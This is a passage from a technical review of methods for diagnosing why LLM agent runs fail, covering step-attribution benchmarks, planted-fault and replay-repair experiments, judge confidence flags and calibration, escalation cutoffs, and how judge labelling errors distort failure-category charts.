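Models did badly at first. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, tested one of the simplest early methods, in which GPT-4o reads the whole transcript once and names the step that caused the failure. It was right for 14.8% of the runs from automatically generated systems and 6.9% of those from hand-built ones. Their own method, which scores each step using the internal activity of a small model, reached 47.6% and 34.5%.

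One difficulty, they argue, is that the consequences of an error can look worse than the error itself. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link early on and spent the later steps on failed attempts to recover. This can also mislead a judge that assigns categories. If a plausible but wrong tool argument leads to a string of error messages and retries, the judge may label the failure as a loop.

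In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had experts record the category of failure, as well as the step where it occurred, for 115 failed runs. The runs came from three sources, with 29 from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents; 42 from Flash, which diagnoses recurring incidents in production systems; and 44 from Magentic-One, a general agent for web and file tasks. The annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those the agent recovered from. They then worked backward from the end of the run to find the earliest failure the agent never recovered from, and assigned this *critical failure* to one of nine categories, such as misinterpreting a tool's output.

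The 44 Magentic-One runs came from Who&When, so they already had expert labels. The two sets of annotations mark the same step in only 16 of them. In one run, the agents recovered from the error that Who&When marks by switching to another tool, and the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of which step to mark, since the same transcript can have a different correct answer under each definition. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses another definition, the *origin*, which is the earliest step at which the run departed from a correct course in a way that led to the failure.

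Barke and colleagues report 42.7 hours of annotation at 20 to 24 minutes per run, which is only enough time for one reading of each run. Many of their reference labels may therefore rest on one person's judgment.

The AgentRx system checks explicit constraints before the judge decides. A model derives the constraints from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the earlier steps of the run. At each step, a program or another model call tests the constraints that apply and logs any violation with its evidence. For example, if an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, one constraint checks that number against the options in the tool's reply. The judge, GPT-5, then reads the run and the log, and may overrule the log.

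| Runs | Number | Most common category's share | Plain judge, correct category | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 29 | 27.6% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| Flash | 42 | 33.3% | 53.9% | 60.3% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 34.1% | 36.4% | 37.1% |

The third column is the score a judge would get by giving every failure the most common label. The plain judge did slightly worse than that on τ-bench and barely better on Magentic-One. The gains are also less certain than they look, because Barke and colleagues tried several versions on the same runs and a different one scored best for each system. On τ-bench the gain is about four runs. On Magentic-One, the best version used a checklist of questions about the categories, and adding the log of violations lowered its accuracy to 25.0%.

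On Flash, the plain judge found the critical step in 80.9% of runs, which was easy because a typical run has three steps, but it chose the right category in only 53.9%. Magentic-One runs contain 6.7 failures on average. The plain judge's category matched at least one of these failures in 58.3% of runs but matched the critical failure in only about 36%, so the judge often identified a real failure other than the critical one.

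In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well judges detect errors at every level of importance. They wrote a separate judge for each aspect of an agent's work, such as its plan or its tool calls, and ran them on 59 transcripts in which experts had annotated 281 errors. Together the judges detected 267 (95%) and located 241 (86%). A single general judge detected 154 (55%) and located 138 (49%).

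These transcripts have nearly five annotated errors each, and a list of them doesn't show which one decided the outcome, so the judges could have a high detection rate without being able to name the cause of a failure. The specialized judges also reported errors that belonged to other judges. The published precision and recall imply that the judge of plan quality caught 27 annotated errors, but people had classed only 10 of these as problems with the plan's quality. The judge of tool calls did much better, with 124 of its 141 in its own category.

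### Planting a fault in a successful run

If researchers insert the error themselves, they don't need an expert to find it. *AgenTracer* (2025) and *Aegis* (2025) start from runs that succeeded. The *Aegis* pipeline holds the agent's randomness fixed, then either alters what the agent receives or replaces its output with a faulty one. The pipeline keeps the altered run only if it fails. Since the same run succeeded without the fault, the fault passes the but-for test. *Who&When Pro* uses this approach to produce 12,326 failures, replaying successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and then adding an error.

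In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) used planted faults to test categories. Their dataset, AgentErrata, contains 303 failures from three agents, with ten kinds of fault in roughly equal numbers. These include repeating steps, stopping too early and acting against the agent's own reasoning. The researchers checked every run by hand, then gave a plain judge the transcripts and the taxonomy.

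| Judge model | Method | Correct category | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain judge | 20.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | AgentScope | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Plain judge | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | AgentScope | 45.9% | 31.4% |

With ten equally common categories, always giving the same answer would score about 10%, so the plain judge was not far above that baseline. AgentScope, the researchers' own method, first turns the transcript into a graph in which each step has a summary of its purpose and action. It then runs a separate check for each kind of failure, such as whether a tool call fits the purpose stated in the previous step, and chooses among the candidates. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because a method scores a hit if any category it predicts is correct, and separate checks can produce several predictions.

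The plain GPT-4o judge named the right step in only 2.8% of failures, so in at least 17.8% of failures it chose the right category but the wrong step. Requiring an exact match is strict, and some of these answers may have been only a step or two off. Others were probably lucky guesses or descriptions of a later effect that happened to belong to the same category. A test that scores only the category counts all of these answers as correct.

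There are several reasons why planted faults might be easier to recognize than natural ones:

- The rest of the transcript comes from a run that worked, so there is little else to blame.
- Every fault belongs to a category on the list, and none is unclear.
- Researchers discard the faults from which the agent recovers, which probably removes many subtle ones.
- The insertion can leave traces, like the cut-off reasoning that Xu and Gao found.

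Editing a finished transcript is especially likely to leave traces, because the agent wrote the later steps without seeing the fault. The experiments in *When Failures Propagate* (2026) avoid this by changing the evidence or the search query at one step and letting the agent continue, so everything that follows is its real response. Bi and colleagues injected some faults by replaying the run, but for faults that span several steps they adjusted the text afterwards.

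A fault's position in the run may also affect how easy it is to identify. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) uses errors planted at random steps, although it notes that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), failures in the middle and later parts of a run leave more concrete evidence, such as conflicting information from the web, than early planning errors do. Faults planted at random steps would therefore include more easy cases than the errors in Who&When.

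The evidence is mixed on whether planted faults are easier to diagnose. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026) compares models on planted faults from *Aegis* and on Who&When, using micro-F1, a score that penalizes both missed and wrong labels. For naming the type of error, OpenAI's o3 scored 22.4 out of 100 on planted faults and 14.9 on Who&When, and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 and 7.0. For naming the faulty agent, o3 scored lower on planted faults (40.3) than on Who&When (53.1). The datasets also differ in other ways, and the original Who&When labels don't include error types, so someone must have added those later.

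Bi and colleagues also found planted faults harder to locate than natural ones. When GPT-4o read each transcript in one pass, it named the exact step for 2.1% of AgentErrata's failures, against 16.7% and 5.2% for the two parts of Who&When. A score on one kind of fault is therefore hard to convert into a score on the other. Training on planted faults can still help with natural failures. *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained on planted faults and repaired failures beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18 points.

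### Repairing the blamed step and running again

A repair can test a judge's explanation of a natural failure. *DoVer* (2025) describes a system that turns the explanation into an edit at the step the judge blamed, replays the edited run and checks whether the outcome changes. If the agent then succeeds, that supports the explanation.

However, one success is weak support, because an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time with nothing changed (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). Trying several repairs makes the problem worse if only one has to succeed. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as causal if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. Suppose the agent would succeed from that step 20% of the time without help. If a judge proposes five useless replacements, the chance that at least one appears to work is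 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The problem disappears when everything after the replaced step is deterministic, and *CausalFlow* uses deterministic re-execution where it can.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, dealt with chance by repeating every run and adding a control group. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, issuing refunds, recalling products and correcting stock. The researchers selected 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat on fresh attempts. A diagnosing model read each complete run, knew that it had failed, and named one step and one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. For the control, they restored the same state, repeated the agent's own action and again let it continue five times. The score is

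causal repair = (share of successes after the replacement) − (share of successes after the original action)

Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models tested. Its repairs succeeded in 55.8% of continuations, 51.3 percentage points more than the controls. The smallest margin over the controls was 32.3 points. No difference between any two models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

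When the researchers restarted runs at random steps without repairing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, probably because many of these steps came before the mistake and gave the agent another chance to avoid it. In another dataset that Canale and Soulis cite, unguided reruns fixed only 6.9% of failures. An evaluator therefore can't assume a fixed success rate for runs without a repair and has to measure it at the same step as the repair. Claude Fable 5.1's repairs succeeded slightly more often than Claude Opus 5.5's (47.7% against 45.5%). But the agents also did better in Fable's control runs, and after subtracting the control success rates, the gain was 42.9 points for Opus and 36.1 for Fable.

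Even a repair that beats its control doesn't prove that the failure had only one cause. In one 44-step run, an agent was handling a customer's claim for late deliveries, and the checker failed the run because the required email was missing or incomplete. The 13 models gave four kinds of diagnosis.

| Replacement | Models | Successes after the replacement | Successes after the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
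| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The new email and the first lookup both seem to rescue the run, but they suggest different categories: a faulty message for the email and missing information for the lookup. The lookups also show that the blamed step may still be the cause even if a repair to it fails, since the same step did better or worse depending on which order the agent read.

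Five continuations per group are weak evidence about a single failure. Even if the first lookup had no effect, three successes among the ten continuations would all fall in the repaired group by chance one time in twelve. The averages over 62 failures are much more reliable than any one diagnosis.

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes alternative repairs, any of which would be enough, from errors that must all be corrected together. The warehouse agent made two errors of the second kind, so testing one repair at a time would wrongly rule out both as causes. This may have happened in some of the five shop failures that no model repaired, although those may just have been difficult. One way to handle such cases is to divide the credit among steps using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. The method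 in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes them, but the researchers validated it only on artificial examples.

Judges also rank differently when they are scored by repair instead of by agreement with a label. In place of a label, Canale and Soulis used the step that the other models blamed most often. GPT-6 Astra chose this step in 87% of failures, more than any other model, but ranked eighth for repair. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.43. Canale and Soulis also cite an earlier finding that always naming the last step is correct for 67% to 96% of failures in some labeled datasets. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to repair the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so always choosing the last step doesn't work when the run has to succeed.

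These experiments test a step and an action, not a category. To validate a category in the same way, researchers need a repair that removes one kind of error and changes nothing else, as Prejzner's did when it rewrote malformed tool calls. They must also return the environment to its earlier state. Canale and Soulis confirmed this by checking that every earlier observation came back identical, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) is a study of which restored runs are fit for analysis. Researchers can't restore the environment as exactly if the agent used a live website or emailed a real customer.

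### When several answers are reasonable

All three designs can be used to score a judge against one right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that this is often a mistake, because the blamed step depends on how an analyst thinks the agents should have approached the task. If one analyst expects a web search first and another accepts starting with code, they may blame different steps, and both can give good reasons.

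The MP-Bench benchmark contains 289 runs. Three experienced AI engineers independently examined every step of every run and marked any that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

MP-Bench keeps these differences by ranking the steps according to how many experts marked them. A model analyzes each run three times, and MP-Bench ranks its steps by how many of the three analyses marked them. The main score, nDCG@5, compares the two rankings. Each of the model's top five steps adds a gain that increases with the number of experts who marked it, divided by log₂(position + 1), so early positions count most. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

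Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on runs from automatically generated systems, where random guessing scored 0.31. On the longer runs from a hand-built system, it scored 0.44 and guessing scored 0.13. Combinations of models from different companies scored up to 0.82 and 0.50, respectively. In and colleagues conclude that models can do this task and that earlier benchmarks underestimated them by accepting only one answer.

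The experts' disagreement supports the first part of the argument, and so does the late-delivery run, where two different repairs worked. The scores are weaker evidence that models are good at the task. The scoring gives partial credit for a list of steps, so 0.79 isn't comparable with the 14.8% that GPT-4o achieved when it had to name one exact step. It is also unclear how many of the steps marked by only one expert reflect a reasonable alternative view, because the other two experts may have missed some and the one who marked them may have been wrong about others.

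Reruns could help separate these cases. For every step they marked, the experts also wrote down what the agent should have done instead, which gives a repair test the replacement action it needs. Where researchers can restore the environment, they could test the competing explanations by trying each expert's correction against a control and seeing which corrections lead to a successful run.

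## What a confidence flag can and cannot tell

If experienced engineers can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure, a judge that must give one answer needs some way to signal doubt. A *confidence flag* is a score or mark that does this, like the confidence score that Vira and Harris used to pick out ambiguous cases in their spatial benchmark. A low score can have at least three causes:

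- The transcript lacks the evidence. If the provider hides the agent's reasoning, nobody may be able to tell a misread requirement from a careless slip. The evaluator needs a fuller record.
- Two categories fit equally well. More evidence won't help, but a tie-break rule or a second label would.
- The judge can't follow the case. A stronger judge or a specialist might find the same failure easy to label.

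A confidence of 0.55 doesn't show the reason for the uncertainty. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) makes the flag more specific for content moderation by letting judges answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Cases with missing evidence go to a senior reviewer, while an unclear definition prompts a change to the policy. None of these answers covers a case the judge can't follow, and the judge may not detect such a case.

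In one experiment, a judge's stated confidence did not track how much information it had. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had a GPT-5.6 model read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, predict how often each side would come up and state its confidence from 0 to 100. Its average confidence was 90.9 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the only information was that the die was weighted, though its predictions were about equally far off. Perhaps the high scores reflected confidence that an even split was the best guess, rather than that it was close to the actual frequencies.

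### Four ways to produce a flag

| Flag | Cost | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, or a low/medium/high grade | Almost nothing | Works with any judge | Scores cluster near the top |
| Margin between the two highest label probabilities | One call, if the provider exposes the probabilities | Finely graded | Reasoning before the label can inflate it |
| Agreement between repeated runs or different judges | One call per run or judge | Doesn't depend on the judge's opinion of itself | Shared mistakes look like certainty |
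| "Unclear" option | Almost nothing | Can include a reason | The judge decides how much doubt is enough |

A model's stated confidence is hard to use with a cutoff chosen in advance. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) reports that the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the items in one question set, so a cutoff of 50 would flag almost nothing. The failure detector in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, sets cutoffs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for low, medium and high confidence and drops any label below the chosen cutoff. How many labels this removes, and whether those labels are incorrect, depends on how the judge uses the scale.

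How often a model is wrongly certain also depends on how it is asked to answer. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short stories that left the answer open. It was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it could hedge in words, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. They tested only this model, with its reasoning mode off, so the gap may be smaller in a frontier judge.

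The margin between the two highest probabilities doesn't show whether the judge has narrowed the answer to two labels or hardly narrowed it at all. For example, a judge might give Local-Only a probability of 0.48, Near-Miss 0.46 and the other three labels 0.02 each. The margin is 0.02, the same as if the five probabilities were 0.22, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19. Storing all five numbers preserves the distinction, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) similarly argues for keeping full probabilities for later statistical analysis. Bachar and colleagues found that asking for reasoning before the answer inflated confidence and harmed calibration, so they used direct answers. This is a problem for failure labelling, where a judge probably needs to reason about a long transcript. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) explores another option, estimating confidence from the judge's internal activity, but this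 requires access to the model's internals.

Disagreement between models is a fairly good sign that a case is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three people label texts from 14 political science studies. Model disagreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes, and ranges from 0 to 0.5. In the seven studies where people agreed most, model disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts on which the people were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they split.

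Agreement between models can be weak evidence that a label is right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that one judge made with high confidence, and the median answer of three other models repeated at least 82 of them. A model's stated confidence may also partly measure how other models would answer. In *A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks*, Zhao and Liu (2025) found a correlation of 0.82 between eight models' average confidence and their agreement with each other. This correlation does not test whether confident labels match human ones.

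An "unclear" option can also trigger a search for more evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence and judges again, and passes the case to a person only if it is still uncertain. For failed agent runs, the equivalent would be to open the agent's files and logs. Judges vary in how often they choose such an option. Claude used it for 15 of 121 responses (12%) in Beesetty's study of maths errors, while inconclusive answers made up less than 5% of Bachar and colleagues' data.

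### Testing a flag against human labels

To test a confidence flag, an evaluator has people label a random sample of failures without seeing the judge's labels. The evaluator then groups the judge's labels by stated confidence and compares each group's accuracy with that confidence. Here is an invented example with 200 failures.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Match the human label | Accuracy | Gap |
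|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 0.80 | 60 | 39 | 65% | 15 points |
| 0.60 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |

A judge is *calibrated* if, among the labels to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct, and likewise for every other value. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of labels in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_i / N) × |accuracy_i − confidence_i|

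In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14. The judge's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 14 percentage points on average.

The flag is still useful, because accuracy is higher when confidence is higher. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the evaluator keeps after applying a confidence cutoff. Accuracy is 69.5% at 100% coverage. Dropping the lowest-confidence group raises it to 74.4% at 80% coverage, and keeping only the highest-confidence group raises it to 80% at 50% coverage. Plotting these points shows how much coverage each cutoff gives up for the gain in accuracy.

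A low ECE alone doesn't make a flag useful. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. If the judge in the example gave every label a confidence of 0.695, its ECE would be zero, but no cutoff could separate correct labels from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well the confidence scores separate them. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The flag in the example has an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a constant score and 1 for a perfect flag.

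These figures need a reasonably large sample. The lowest group has only 40 labels, so the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 35% to 65%. Any mistakes in the human labels also affect the test.

### How well judges' confidence works

Language models used as judges in 2025 were mostly overconfident. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on 350 hard pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair was correct and the other subtly wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo, with GPT-4o at 39. Asking GPT-4o ten times and using the share of matching answers as its confidence raised its ECE to 47, so it often repeated the same mistake.

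Newer judges can do much better on the same kind of task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 judges, including GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-6 Astra gave a confidence of at least 0.9, it was wrong on 2.0% of pairs from that hard test and 3.5% from an easier one. Its AUROC was about 0.9 on both. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions, found that newer models were not always better calibrated.

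High confidence can also be nearly uninformative on an unsuitable task. Li and colleagues had three judges, including GPT-5.4, look for hallucinations in general responses without reference text. The judges matched 54% to 56% of the human labels, where guessing would match half, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96.

The closest evidence to failure labelling comes from Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Five models and three people applied 72 codes to teachers' messages to an AI system, and each message could receive several codes. Overall, people had also assigned 66% of the codes to which a model gave a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 29% of those below 0.7. The models used the scale very differently:

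- Claude Opus 4.8's agreement with people rose steadily from 17% in its lowest group to 83% at 0.9 or above.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement was nearly flat between 0.5 and 0.9, so only its top group stood out.
- GPT-4o never gave a confidence above 0.9. A cutoff there would have sent every one of its codes to a person.

Agreement among the models also predicted agreement with people, who had assigned 12% of the codes that only one model chose and 63% of those that all five chose. These figures measure agreement with human codes, which were not clearly better than the models' codes. An expert who compared the two without knowing their source preferred the human codes in 51.5% of decided cases. None of these studies used failure categories, so we don't know how accurate a judge's labels are at a score of 0.90 in a failure analysis until someone tests that judge with that taxonomy.

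### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge or a person

Rather than trust the number itself, an evaluator can use human labels to choose a cutoff. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this in a way that comes with a guarantee. If λ is the cutoff and α the rate of disagreement the evaluator will tolerate, then

P(judge's label = human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The evaluator also chooses δ, the accepted risk that an unlucky sample leads to a cutoff whose true disagreement rate exceeds α. The procedure starts with a very high cutoff and a sample of human-labeled cases. It counts the disagreements above the cutoff, calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, and lowers the cutoff as long as the bound stays below α.

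The smaller the sample, the further the upper bound sits above the observed disagreement rate. Suppose α and δ are both 10%. If the judge disagrees with people on 3 of 50 cases above the cutoff, the observed rate is 6%, but the upper bound is about 13%, so the cutoff fails. With 12 disagreements in 200 cases, the observed rate is still 6%, but the bound is about 9%, so the cutoff passes.

Jung and colleagues used a chain of judges, starting with the cheap Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. Each case moved along the chain until a judge was confident enough to label it. For judging summaries, they used 500 labeled cases and aimed for 90% agreement with people. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chain reached that target 90.8% of the time, compared with 47.5% for GPT-4 with a confidence cutoff chosen from the observed agreement rate alone. The chain labeled 55.7% of the cases on average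 and left the rest without a verdict.

The guarantee assumes that the labeled sample comes from the same population as the cases to be judged, and that disagreement tends to rise as the cutoff falls. A new model may fail in new ways, which would break the first assumption. However, the method still worked when Jung and colleagues calibrated it on some chat models and tested it on others. They tested only preferences between two answers, but the formula applies to any label that can be compared with a human's.

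The main limitation for a failure chart is that the guarantee applies only to average accuracy over all the kept cases. If 900 labels in common categories are 95% accurate and 100 in a rare category are 45% accurate, overall accuracy is still 90%. Accuracy could differ between models in the same way. A guarantee for each category or model requires a separate labeled sample for each.

More recent results show that passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge can save money without losing accuracy. Li and colleagues used JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only label probabilities, and sent cases where its confidence was below 0.9 to GPT-6 Astra. They sent on 31% of 1,610 pairs. The combination was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much. It could beat the stronger judge because the two judges made different mistakes.

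The right cutoff depended on the data. A cutoff of 0.9 sent 25% of the easier pairs and 65% of the hard ones to the stronger judge. When that judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, the selection procedure chose a cutoff of 0.7, which lost 4.8 points on the hard pairs, probably because only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose it were hard. Choosing the cutoff with a lower confidence bound, much as Jung and colleagues did, cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to 5% with about 100 labels. The quality of the cheap judge also matters. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), one small judge had to forward 80% of cases to come within a point of Claude Opus, while a better one matched Opus after forwarding 17%.

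Whether a person should review a label depends partly on cost. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so a review is worth paying for only when the label has more than about a 64% chance of being wrong. On one test set, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, trusting every label cost $127. Using the probability margin, the best single signal, to choose which cases to review cost $132. A small model trained to combine several signals reduced the cost to $38.

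Reviewing cases that people can't agree on also wastes a person's time. Lail therefore estimated the judge's ignorance separately from disagreement among people, using sentence pairs with labels from 100 people each. Collecting more labels for the 10% of pairs with the highest estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing pairs by total uncertainty. However, choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did almost as well.

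None of these methods catches errors that the judge makes with high confidence. In the invented test of 200 failures, 20 of the 61 errors had a stated confidence of 0.95. To find such errors, someone also has to check a random sample of the accepted labels.

### How dropping flagged cases creates a false difference

Even an accurate flag can distort a comparison if the evaluator drops the flagged cases. Suppose models X and Y each have 100 failures, 50 of type A and 50 of type B. The judge flags 10 of X's type A failures and 40 of Y's, and labels all the others correctly. Among the unflagged cases, type A makes up 40 of X's 90 failures (44%) and 10 of Y's 60 (17%). Dropping the flagged cases therefore creates a 28-point difference between two models with the same mix of failures.

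In general, if a is the true share of type A, and k_A and k_B are the fractions of each type that remain after dropping, the chart shows

share of A = a·k_A / (a·k_A + (1 − a)·k_B)

This equals a only if the flag removes the same fraction of both types or one type never occurs. Accuracy on the remaining labels doesn't guarantee this, since it was 100% in the example. Such a pattern could easily arise if recognising type A requires reading the model's reasoning and only Y's provider hides that reasoning.

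Dropping cases can also distort comparisons between judges. The confidence tests in *VERA* (2026) leave out "unsure" verdicts, so each judging setup is scored on a different set of cases. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting how often a model declines to answer alongside its accuracy, separately for each type of problem. Reporting flag rates the same way would show the difference between X and Y, whose rates are 10% and 40%.

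| Treatment of flagged cases | Type A in model X | Type A in model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 44% | 17% |
| Shown as their own share | 40%, with 10% flagged | 10%, with 40% flagged |
| Bounds over all possible assignments | 40% to 50% | 10% to 50% |
| Labeled correctly by people | 50% | 50% |

Showing flagged cases as their own share does no harm, but a hurried reader may still compare the 40% with the 10% and conclude that X has more type A failures.

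Nakamura and colleagues propose bounds for ambiguous texts that count either none or all of the flagged cases as type A, which makes that mistake harder. The true difference between X and Y could then be anything from 10 points in Y's favour to 40 in X's, so the data don't show which model has more type A failures. The bounds assume that every unflagged label is correct, and they become too wide to be useful when the judge flags many cases. With more than two categories, an evaluator can narrow the bounds by recording which labels remain plausible for each flagged case. A failure that could only be Local-Only or Near-Miss then doesn't widen the range for Evasion.

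Of these remedies, only having people label the flagged cases can recover the true shares. At the 20 to 24 minutes per run that Barke and colleagues report, labeling the 50 flagged failures would take about 17 to 20 hours. Human labeling works best when the judge couldn't follow the case. If the transcript lacks the evidence, people will have to guess too, and those failures should stay in the flagged share. Labeling a random sample of the flagged cases reduces the work, but the evaluator should sample each model separately, because the kinds of failure flagged may differ between models.

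## How labelling errors change a failure distribution

Dropping uncertain cases can distort a failure chart, but so can keeping them all, because some labels will be wrong and the errors are rarely spread evenly across the categories.

### From true shares to observed shares

The observed share of a label is a sum over the true categories. For each category, multiply its true share by the chance that the judge gives that label to one of its failures, then add up the results. Let p_i be the true share of category i, q_j the observed share of label j, and φ_ij the probability that the judge gives label j to a failure of category i. Then

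q_j = Σ_i φ_ij p_i, or in matrix form, q = Φᵀp

Φ is the confusion matrix, and Φᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped.

Suppose that a model's failures are 50% type A, 30% type B and 20% type C. The judge labels 90% of the A failures correctly and calls the other 10% B. It gets 80% of the B failures right and calls 20% A, and it gets 90% of the C failures right and calls 10% A. The observed share of A is

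0.50 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.53

The same sum gives 29% for B and 18% for C. The judge mislabelled 13% of the failures, but no share moved by more than 3 points. A lost 5 points to B and gained 8 from B and C, so most of the errors offset each other.

### Equal errors usually shrink a difference

With only two categories, "A" and "not A", two numbers describe the judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of true A failures that it labels A, and *specificity* is the share of the others that it labels not A. If θ is the true share of A, the general equation becomes

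observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

When the judge has the same error rates on two models, the last term is the same for both and drops out of the difference:

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the true categories. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.8, J is 0.6, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 12. For example, true shares of 50% and 30% appear as 50% and 38%.

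Labelling errors move a category's measured share toward a fixed point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the judge overstates any share below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and understates any share above it. For a judge with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the fixed point is 50%. A true share of 50% would therefore stay the same, but 30% would appear as 38% and 10% as 26%, so rare problems can look much more common than they are.

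With three or more categories, a judge with the same error rates for both models can reverse a small gap between them. The judge from the A, B and C example labels 20% of B failures and 10% of C failures as A. Model X's true shares of A, B and C are 50%, 10% and 40%, and model Y's are 48%, 50% and 2%. X has a slightly larger true share of A failures, but the chart shows 51% for X and 53% for Y, because Y has many more B failures for the judge to mistake for A.

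### Different errors can create a difference

*Differential error* is more serious because it can make models that fail in exactly the same way appear very different. Suppose two models both have true shares of 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, but the judge often mistakes the second model's A failures for B.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels given to A failures | 90% A, 10% B | 60% A, 40% B |
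| Labels given to B failures | 80% B, 20% A | 90% B, 10% A |
| Labels given to C failures | 90% C, 10% A | 90% C, 10% A |
| Observed shares of A, B and C | 53%, 29%, 18% | 35%, 47%, 18% |

In the chart, the most common category is A for the first model and B for the second. A team using the chart to set priorities would work on different problems in the two models, although their failures are the same.

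Collecting more failures doesn't remove the false 18-point gap in A. The gap would already be statistically significant in an ordinary test with 100 failures per model. With 10,000, the error bars would be tiny but the gap would still be false, because the error bars account only for random variation in which failures were sampled.

### Right shares from wrong labels

Public health researchers have studied this problem for decades in *verbal autopsy*, a method for places where few deaths have a medical certificate. Interviewers ask relatives about the dead person's symptoms, and a doctor or a program assigns a cause from the answers. Health ministries mostly want the share of deaths from each cause, so researchers measure the accuracy of the shares separately from the accuracy of individual labels.

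Murray, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Robust metrics for assessing the performance of different verbal autopsy cause assignment*, illustrate the difference with the following confusion matrix for an invented method.

| True cause | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| B | 4% | 60% | 36% |
| C | 6.5% | 58.5% | 35% |

If the true shares are 14% A, 51% B and 35% C, the equation gives observed shares of 14%, 51% and 34%. These are almost exactly right, although only 53% of the individual labels are correct. If the true shares of B and C are swapped, to 35% and 51%, the observed shares are 15%, 51% and 34%. The chart hardly changes, but it now overstates B by 16 points and understates C by 17.

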